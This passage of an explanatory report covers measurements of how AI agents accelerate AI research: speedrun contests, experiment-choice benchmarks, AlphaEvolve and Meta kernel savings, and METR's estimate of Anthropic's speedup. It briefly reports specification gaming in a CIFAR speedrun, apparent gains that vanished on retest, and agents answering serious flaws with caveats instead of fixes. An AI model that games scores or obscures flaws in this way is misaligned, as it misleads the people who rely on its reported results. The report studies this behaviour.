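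*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a result between the two extremes. Within ten rounds, its automated search cut the training time of a less optimised nanoGPT recipe from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, a 1.8-fold speedup. The models often produced useful ideas but tended to run out of better ones early.

In Prime Intellect's test, the models all found similar ideas, and their results differed because of how they ran experiments. Weak models dropped an idea after one bad run or blamed it for failures caused by their own bugs. Strong models repeated borderline results, removed changes that had stopped helping and retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe. Fable 5 also tried combining pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helped together. These habits take time to produce gains. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day and another 284 over more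 than a week after that.

The ranking is somewhat noisy. Two runs by the same model with the same setup finished about 54 steps apart after a day, which is 8% of the gap. Prime Intellect usually launched three or more runs per model and continued only the most promising, so the scores are closer to a model's best result than to its average. The large differences are still unlikely to be due to chance.

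### What the gains cost

In RE-Bench, a 2024 set of AI research tasks, agents did better than human experts when both had little time, but the experts did better when both had more. *Expenditure horizon* (METR, 2026) builds a measure on this pattern. It estimates the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement, and above which people become better value than the agent.

METR applied the measure to the speedrun in July 2026. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400. METR then started six agents from a record that people had set in March, spending up to about $10,000 on each, and estimated horizons of $0 to $3,000. At METR's rounded price of $2,500 per 1%, the best agents were as cost-effective as people at a gain of about 1.2%, and people were more cost-effective for larger gains.

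GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR found none when it retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 70% of them. The human costs are rough estimates, and METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. A cheaper setup would probably not have changed the horizons much, because the agents' progress levelled off.

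None of the six agents was as strong as Fable 5, so the dollar figures are probably out of date. Prime Intellect's results suggest that newer models keep making progress for longer. But Fable 5 needed 811 experiments over 8.7 days on eight chips to save 17% of a very short training run. That much compute is worth using only if the same recipe works on a much larger run or on a great many small ones.

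### Choosing experiments

An agent can also save research compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. The model under test, the Researcher, only describes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each of the eight tasks covers a problem from AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, and allows 40 hours on one H100 chip.

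Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task with the same compute budget and the same coding model, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2. This multiplier applies to experiment compute and does not directly measure the compute needed to train the resulting model.

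The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per run, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

A second measure from the same runs, which compares the final scores of model and expert regardless of how much compute each used, grew much more slowly. It doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Agents' speed at matching an expert's result improved faster than their ability to exceed it. Reaching the same result sooner still helps a developer short of compute, but the measured saving is in time on a single chip, so a multiplier of 2.3 does not mean that a developer could do the same research with 2.3 times fewer chips.

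The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. The best of them began by measuring the random variation between runs and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to pack several training runs into one experiment, which made it less likely to abandon a bad idea partway through. *rTaste* (2026) points to a similar weakness. Its agents proposed five cheap experiments based on a recent paper, forecast the results and ranked the proposals, but they were weaker at judging their own proposals.

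### Research without a score

In the tests so far, the agent can check its progress against a numerical score. Jaffe and Sherburn hid that score in four of their tasks, telling the agent only that it existed, so the agent had to devise its own measure of success. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the human experts could see their scores.

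"Shadow evaluations" remove the target altogether. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a July 2026 study based on two AI papers, whose authors wrote down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use to answer them. The agents could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. The original authors reviewed the results and rejected both agent-written papers.

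The agents ran experiments and wrote complete papers, so they could handle the practical work. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When automated reviews found serious problems, the agents added caveats instead of trying another approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the model-use budget unspent.

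Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have favoured their own approach. The study's leaders are well known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, though they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. One commenter pointed out that failures to manage time and money may come from the scaffold rather than the model. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents fail at open-ended research than of how often they fail.

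The tests gave more consistent results on whether agents come up with new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the agents' final submissions for structural components that were new to the literature, and it found none. The winning methods in Prime Intellect's 153 runs all resembled published ones. METR found that the four speedrun records that credited an AI agent as of April 2026 used shallow or moderately deep ideas, though one of those agents also found a bug that people had missed for months. In a contest to train an image classifier quickly, described in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule, and only Fable went well beyond such adjustments.

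But the human experts in *TasteVal* did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified one. In the speedrun, where contributors had months to work, METR classified a third of the records after January 2025 as inventions. A few days may be too short for anyone to develop a new method. No public test has given agents as much time as the speedrun's human contributors had.

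### From small tests to large training runs

The speedrun model is so small that an agent can test every idea at the same scale as the run it is trying to improve. A developer cannot train a leading model 811 times, so it has to test ideas on small models and predict which will still help at full size. Neither the speedrun nor *TasteVal* measures that skill. METR notes that the effect of a training method on the largest models may become clear only after a developer has spent millions of dollars on training. *MLS-Bench*, a set of 140 tasks, comes closer to measuring this skill because it requires agents to show that an improvement holds across settings and scales.

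Some ideas from small contests do work on large models. Muon, an optimizer that a human contributor introduced in the speedrun's third record, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Other ideas probably won't transfer, and Prime Intellect has little confidence that the methods its agents found would help in real training. Small tests can also mislead by undervaluing gains that grow with scale or favouring tricks that help only small models.

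The tests are a better guide to work whose results a developer can measure in minutes or hours, without training a leading model from scratch. This includes faster kernels, cheaper inference and parts of post-training. Even the leaders of the shadow evaluations expect quick progress on this work, and they note that companies already use agents for it. But in *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents had four hours on a GPU to improve the training algorithm in one of ten research projects, and they succeeded sometimes but not reliably.

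Agents are strongest at applying published methods, so they should help most where a developer's training code lags behind the literature. The leading companies have probably adopted most of the useful public methods, which leaves their agents with smaller savings of the kind seen in the speedrun. An agent could therefore help a weaker developer catch up with the best published methods, but it would help much less in matching a leader whose advantage comes from secret methods.

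## Savings in production systems

When a company puts an AI-written improvement into daily use, it can measure the savings at full scale. Google has published unusually detailed figures on such savings, nearly all from AlphaEvolve, its program-writing agent. In systems that Google's engineers had already tuned carefully, the savings are about 1% of compute. Other companies have reported speedups of two or four times, mostly from code that was much less efficient to begin with.

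### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs any version of the program and scores it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the search that follows:

1. The system draws some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one for producing many candidates and a stronger one for occasional better ones.
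3. The evaluator runs each new program. Candidates can face quick tests first, so that only those that pass go on to slower ones.
4. Promising programs go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

The database keeps a varied collection of good programs, because a search that kept only the current best could get stuck refining one idea. Results were worse when the researchers turned evolution off and gave the model the same starting program every time. Results were also worse when they used only a small language model, so the search should improve as language models do.

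The evaluator filters out the language model's mistakes, so the search can run through thousands of proposals without a person checking each one. Relying on an evaluator also limits the method to problems that a computer can score. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible, which is enough to time a kernel or simulate a scheduler but far too little to test a new training method at the scale of a leading model.

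### About 1% at Google

One saving came from improving Borg, the software that assigns jobs to Google's machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs, so any idle processor capacity is wasted. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula that ranks the available machines for each job. It favours machines with plenty of room where the job would use similar shares of the free processor capacity and free memory, so that neither runs out long before the other. Google tested the formula in a simulator, checked it on recent workloads that hadn't been used in the search, and then installed it everywhere. On average it recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The formula is based only on processors and memory, so it is unclear how much of the recovered capacity is on AI chips.

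The other saving came from speeding up a matrix-multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. A chip multiplies large matrices in tiles, and the best tile size depends partly on the shapes of the matrices and the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve used half of a set of matrix shapes collected from real use to develop a rule for choosing tile sizes, and the researchers tested the rule on the other half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

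These two figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training run. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19% less time, and saving 19% of the time on 5% of the run shortens the whole run by about 1% (0.187 × 0.053 ≈ 0.01).

AlphaEvolve also made an attention kernel 32% faster for one model that Google runs on GPUs, and the code around that kernel 15% faster. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the kernel's speedup as up to 32.5%. These speedups can't be converted into compute saved, because Google has not published how much of the model's running time this code takes up, and it presented the result as a source of future savings.

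AlphaEvolve's early help with chip design probably saved nothing. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's own AI chip, and Google adopted the change. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the software used in later design stages independently found the same redundancy.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an impact report from a year later, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. It mentions a counterintuitive circuit that went into the chips, but gives no figures for speed or power. Most of the infrastructure gains it quantifies are in storage. Spanner, Google's database, now writes 20% less data for each unit a user stores, and new compiler strategies cut the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for what to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken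 people months.

The report gives no new figure for Gemini's training time or Google's total compute, so outsiders can't tell whether further savings followed the first ones. Further savings matter because each one raises efficiency only once. Google describes the scheduling gain as continuous, but this means that the machines stay better packed, not that Google saves another 0.7% each year. Training efficiency for language models is usually estimated to grow about threefold a year. Matching that rate with 1% savings would take about 110 of them every year, and each would have to keep its full effect when combined with the others.

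### Factors of two and four elsewhere

Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects results from early users. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. According to InfoQ (2026), the new code also kept training reproducible down to the last bit, which rules out some fast operations whose results vary slightly between runs.

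Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training and running of its models of atomic forces about fourfold. *How Schrödinger sped up molecular discovery by 4x with Alphaevolve* (Sanu and Nawalgaria, 2026) attributes the gain to changes in the step that adds up long-range forces between atoms. This step often relied on simple loops that handled items one after another. AlphaEvolve replaced the loops with matrix multiplications, which GPUs are built to run in parallel. The speed score rose from 7.9 to nearly 30.

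Human engineers can get gains of this size from a similar starting point. Klarna's project leader builds models that learn from billions of payment events, according to the Google Cloud speaker profile *Rex Lin*. Nvidia describes a comparable model at Revolut, another financial company, whose engineers raised training throughput two to five times over a baseline that padded short records with blanks so that all records were the same length.

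Small training budgets help explain why such waste persists. Revolut's larger models took about two weeks to train on 16 to 32 GPUs. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the most expensive of those runs cost about $32,000, so doubling its speed would save $16,000. By contrast, a 1% saving on the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024 would be worth $5 million. A leading developer can therefore pay experts to find 1% savings, while a smaller company may not find it worthwhile to pay them even to double a run's speed. AI makes tuning cheaper, which helps most where expert time used to cost more than it saved.

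AlphaEvolve's search may find nothing new where experts have already done the work. Slides from a talk on Google's compiler work, published by the open-source compiler project LLVM (2025), report two such cases. AlphaEvolve's rule for one standard optimisation began 33% worse than the benchmark and finished 0.2% worse, about as good as hand-written rules. Its rule for another improved from 0.55% worse to 0.15% worse. AlphaEvolve did better on a newer problem in the compiler for Google's AI models, where a preliminary result beat the hand-written rules by 7%, though that figure is based on an estimate of running cost.

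A program's age alone is a poor guide to how well engineers have tuned it. Kinaxis, a supply-chain company, cut more than 90% from the running time of algorithms it calls highly mature, as measured on benchmark datasets. The customer results come from a product announcement, which would be unlikely to mention failed trials. They rarely include the resources used in the search, which for Klarna meant evaluating thousands of programs.

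### Meta's custom kernels

Meta has reported larger gains than Google in its own production systems. Its agent, KernelEvolve, searches through hundreds of versions of a kernel, much as AlphaEvolve does. Meta (2026) reports that the agent raised the throughput of one advertising model on Nvidia GPUs by more than 60%, which means the same work could run on about 37% fewer GPUs. It also raised the training throughput of another model on Meta's own chips by more than 25%. *KernelEvolve* (2025), the technical paper, reports speedups of 1.25 to 17 times on production workloads, but Meta has not published a fleet-wide saving.

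The 60% gain is surprising because the model already used optimised kernels from chip vendors' libraries. Meta attributes the gain to gaps in these libraries, which cover only common operations. Its advertising models also use many custom operations, such as steps that prepare raw user data, and these often run on slow general-purpose code. Each combination of chip, model and operation may need its own kernel, so there are thousands to write, far more than Meta's experts can tune by hand.

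Expressed as the share of the old running time that turned out to be avoidable, the reported gains compare as follows:

| Work | Reported gain | Avoidable share of old time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole Gemini training run | 1% less time | 1% |
| One kernel in that run | 1.23× | 19% |
| Meta advertising model, training | over 1.25× | over 20% |
| Meta advertising model, inference | over 1.6× | over 37% |
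| Klarna model, training | 2× | 50% |
| Schrödinger models, training and inference | about 4× | about 75% |

Kernel tuning can bring repeated gains because new chips and models keep arriving with untuned code. Meta, for example, planned four generations of its own chip in two years. But much of this work brings each new system up to normal efficiency sooner, without raising the efficiency a well-tuned system can reach. The saving in labour may matter more, since Meta says tuning that took experts weeks now takes hours.

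### Faster matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, so a method that needed far fewer operations could in principle save compute almost everywhere. The standard method uses n³ multiplications for two n×n matrices, or 8 for 2×2 matrices and 64 for 4×4. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Applying his method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 49. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

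A scheme for multiplying small matrices also works for large ones. It divides each large matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, multiplies the blocks with 48 products instead of 64, and computes each of those products the same way. Each fourfold increase in the matrix width n then multiplies the number of operations by 48, so the number of operations grows as n to the power log₄48, or about 2.79, compared with 2.81 for Strassen's method.

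In practice, the scheme uses at most 2% fewer multiplications per step than Strassen's method. As published, it doesn't help with neural networks, which use real numbers, because it relies on complex multiplications, each of which takes at least three real ones. Google's reports list no production use of it. The faster Gemini kernel uses better tile sizes but the same underlying multiplication method.

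OpenAI's results from autumn 2026 concern the lowest exponent that any method of matrix multiplication can achieve. The best known value had been about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in October that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. In November it released a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean.

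A lower exponent means that the number of operations grows more slowly as matrices get larger, but the total also depends on a constant factor. If a fast method takes K × n^2.25 operations to multiply two n × n matrices and the standard method takes n³, the fast method takes fewer only when n exceeds K^(4/3). That threshold is 10,000 if K is 1,000, which is within the range of matrix widths that AI models use, but 100 million if K is a million. Storing one matrix of that larger size at two bytes per entry would fill the memory of 250,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

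OpenAI's October proof showed that the exponent was achievable but did not construct an algorithm. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a review of the company's AI-generated mathematics, notes that the proof gives "no competitive finite matrix size". Pass then built an explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), but calls it "galactic" because its constants are enormous. In the older line of research, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowers the previous record by about 0.00002, but it also gives no matrix size at which the new method would become faster than existing ones.

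Even methods with modest constants are hard to use. Theorists can ignore additions because they don't affect the exponent, but a chip still has to perform them. Strassen's original method replaces one multiplication in eight with 14 extra additions. AI chips have special circuits that make multiplying matrices much faster than adding them separately. The additions also move more data through memory. Weinstein (2026), in *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?*, observes that it is still hard to beat conventional methods with fast ones in everyday computing.

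## Acceleration measured inside the leading companies

Google's savings measure AI's effect on particular pieces of code, but a developer's overall progress depends on thousands of such improvements, most of them secret, and on how much hardware it adds in the meantime. AI companies have published many figures on the inputs to their research, such as how many tokens their staff use and how much code their models write, and some of these grew more than tenfold within a year. Progress in the capability of the finished models has sped up far less. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

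### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees studied Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though it accepts free use of the companies' models.

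METR's main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Like the scale Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, it can score a model tested on only some of the benchmarks. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divide the later slope by the earlier one.

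METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions, for example about the spread of task difficulty, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

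When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which summarizes the assessment, gives METR's two possible explanations. The index may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were and so exaggerate the later improvement, in which case 1.4 is more accurate. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, and their inflated scores could hide some of Anthropic's real acceleration.

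Based on released models alone, Claude Mythos Preview could have been a one-off jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. Anthropic's analysis is consistent with this, as it placed Claude Opus 4.7 within error of the old trend. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the newer, unreleased models rule out a one-off jump, and notes that they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR was more cautious, judging only that these models make a lasting change more plausible than a one-off jump.

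Most of the METR team concluded that progress was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this on the index and on evidence they could not publish. Some members disagreed, and METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate was higher than some close observers had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

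The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, with clear instructions and gradable answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts how well it carries over to more complex work. An experiment in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives reason for that doubt. The company gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and a scoring rule designed by people. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

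Top scores on the benchmarks are also nearing the maximum, which makes the newest models harder to place on the index. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### How much of the speedup AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, but says this is substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause, and the company's staff did not agree on how much was due to AI. If the 80% guess is right, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast on METR's main estimate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about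 1.3 times as fast on the estimate that includes all developers.

So far, AI has contributed mainly by helping people do their own research faster. One researcher told METR that setting up a test of one idea once took a day or two, so colleagues left some experiments undone. With AI help, they now test far more of their ideas. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life".

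Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That evidence included forecasts, details of bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress. The missing estimates matter most for judging effective compute, because outsiders now have to infer the compute multiplier from benchmark scores. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

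METR also depends on companies' goodwill for access, and it admits that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

METR nevertheless contradicted Anthropic, whose public risk report of August 2026 had put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but also described a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated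 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From faster progress to faster software

If overall progress doubles in speed while hardware grows as before, software progress must have more than doubled in speed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the hardware rate, h, and the software rate, s. If the total rate doubles and h stays the same, the new software rate s′ must satisfy

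s′ + h = 2(s + h)

which gives

s′ / s = 2 + h/s

Software progress must now be 3 times as fast as before if software used to grow as fast as hardware, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to grow twice as fast as hardware. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The result looks more dramatic as a yearly multiplier, because doubling a rate on a logarithmic scale means squaring the yearly growth factor. Suppose training compute grows 5-fold a year, the rate given earlier for the largest training runs. If the compute multiplier used to grow 3-fold a year, overall progress was 15-fold a year. Doubling that rate makes it 225-fold, so the compute multiplier must now grow 45-fold. If the multiplier used to grow 10-fold a year, as Ho guessed, it must now grow 500-fold. If overall progress were only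 1.4 times as fast as before, the new figures would be about 9-fold and 48-fold.

A 500-fold gain in one year is hard to believe, especially next to the 1.21-fold saving that one of Anthropic's best models found in the nanoGPT speedrun. The conversion assumes that each extra point on the index always takes the same proportional increase in effective compute, which may no longer be true. Developers now do a lot of post-training on tasks that a computer can grade, and this may raise benchmark scores with little compute without making other kinds of training much more efficient. Anthropic's hardware may also have grown faster or slower than 5-fold a year. The calculation is therefore better evidence that software progress sped up than it is for any particular yearly multiplier.

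### The labour uplift this would take

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so making them twice as fast does not make software progress twice as fast. Cotra models this with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that multiplies inputs together after raising each to a fixed power. If research labour L and experiment compute E are equally important, then

rate of software progress ∝ L^0.5 × E^0.5

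With experiment compute held constant, labour has to increase by the square of the software speedup, so speeding up software progress 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Applying the same steps to METR's other figures shows how much depends on the starting estimate. The table assumes that AI caused the whole speedup and that software used to grow between one and two times as fast as hardware:

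| Overall progress, compared with before | Software progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.45–1.6× | 2.1–2.6× |
| 1.4× | 1.6–1.8× | 2.6–3.2× |
| 2× | 2.5–3× | 6.3–9× |
| 3× | 4–5× | 16–25× |

Moving from 1.4 to 2 in the left-hand column multiplies the required uplift by about two and a half, and METR's published data are compatible with both values. The weight given to labour matters less. Greenblatt has suggested an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which would lower the uplift needed in the 2× row to between 5.3 and 7.4.

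Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 to allow for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new compute multiplier takes more work to find than the last. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset this and kept progress steady. Anthropic can't hire people much faster than it used to, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to keep progress at the new pace. After several months at that pace, the uplift needed today is larger than the uplift that first doubled the rate. Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain and says it could be substantially higher or lower.

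Claiming an uplift of 10 in this sense is extraordinary, because it means that everything a researcher does, including reading and thinking, happens ten times as fast. Giving every researcher nine assistants would achieve much less, because ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one.

### How much faster staff feel

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees voted with emoji on how much their most capable internal model sped up their own work. The average answer was about 12 times. Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to the estimate of 10, but the match is weak support because both numbers are so rough. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. An employee thinking of programming that AI now does in minutes may give a high number even if meetings, decisions and waiting for results take as long as ever.

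Anthropic got a smaller figure from an earlier survey of 130 people from its research teams, in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower.

METR has long been sceptical of such surveys. In May 2026, it reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still runs its own surveys and considers them a cheap and useful complement to other evidence, but warns that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately.

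The best-known evidence that people misjudge their own speed comes from a METR experiment in early 2025. METR randomly decided which tasks open-source programmers could use AI for. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but on average it had made them about 20% slower. Some had little experience with the tools, which is not a problem at Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same factor of about 1.5, their 12× speedup would shrink to 8×. But nobody knows whether the error grows with the size of the speedup.

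Repeating the experiment has become difficult. In February 2026, METR reported that many developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. This probably biased the measured speedup downward, since the people who benefit most are the most likely to refuse. Cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who took part, and METR could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR believes AI speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but has only very weak evidence of how much.

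### Working back from the amount of code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated how the increase affects research output in a July 2026 analysis, which some of his METR colleagues dispute. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not help with the other half. In a Cobb-Douglas model, 8 times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

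The estimated uplift stays close to 2.8 across a wide range of assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work. If it can't, AI would have to make coding at least 23 times as fast to explain the 8-fold rise, because researchers would spend less of their time coding and more on other work. If code is a good substitute, a smaller speedup explains the same rise, because researchers would spend nearly all their time coding.

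The quality of the code matters more. Kwa's estimate drops to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and to between 1.8 and 2.1 if AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a rough central figure from the early-2025 experiment. Researchers may also write programs that add little to their research and that they wouldn't have written by hand. People at METR, for example, have built a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks and have redone all of a project's statistics for a single check. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone and notes that a modest speedup in the rest of the work would raise the total.

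With Greenblatt's exponents, the simple estimate of 2.8 would make research as a whole about 1.8 times as fast. If that figure describes the speed of software progress, overall progress including hardware would be only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast, under the assumptions in the table above. Kwa's estimate is for the spring of 2026 and covers only code, so it does not contradict an estimate of 2 for October. But it shows that a large, measured increase in code is compatible with the low end of METR's range. The estimate also fits Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI had sped up its progress by well under a factor of 2, mostly in engineering rather than research judgement.

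### Work that AI leads

Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish this measure, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how each company divides its compute.

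The Chinese news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI working entirely on its own). AI "leads" work rated one level below AL5, which means it does most of the task from a general instruction while people supervise. No work reached AL5, but more than 90% reached at least the level at which AI collaborates with people.

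This is also an input measure, since it describes who does the work, not how quickly the models improve. If the 26% had taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of only 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger because AI also helps with most of the rest, or smaller because supervision takes time. Anthropic's models also rated their own contribution, so the rise since February is more informative than the level, provided the raters' standards stayed the same.

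OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on AI use. It reports that median token use of its coding agent in the research department was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. They run on chips that OpenAI could otherwise use for experiments.

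*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's follow-up report from November 2026, classifies lines of code, numbers of experiments and the company's own version of the capability index as outputs. For effective compute, however, code and experiments are closer to inputs, because an experiment may find nothing and code may never go into a model. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown a lot since 2025, so AI may explain only part of the increase.

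Success rates are a better guide to what the agents contribute. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 at several levels of difficulty. Staff also report that agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure. Attendance fell in 2026 at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But in the six months to July, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

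Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, so OpenAI expects its overall progress to speed up less than its output of code and experiments. As agents take over more of the routine work, researchers will spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and the supply of compute may limit progress more than it does now.

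## Theoretical limits and models of self-reinforcing gains

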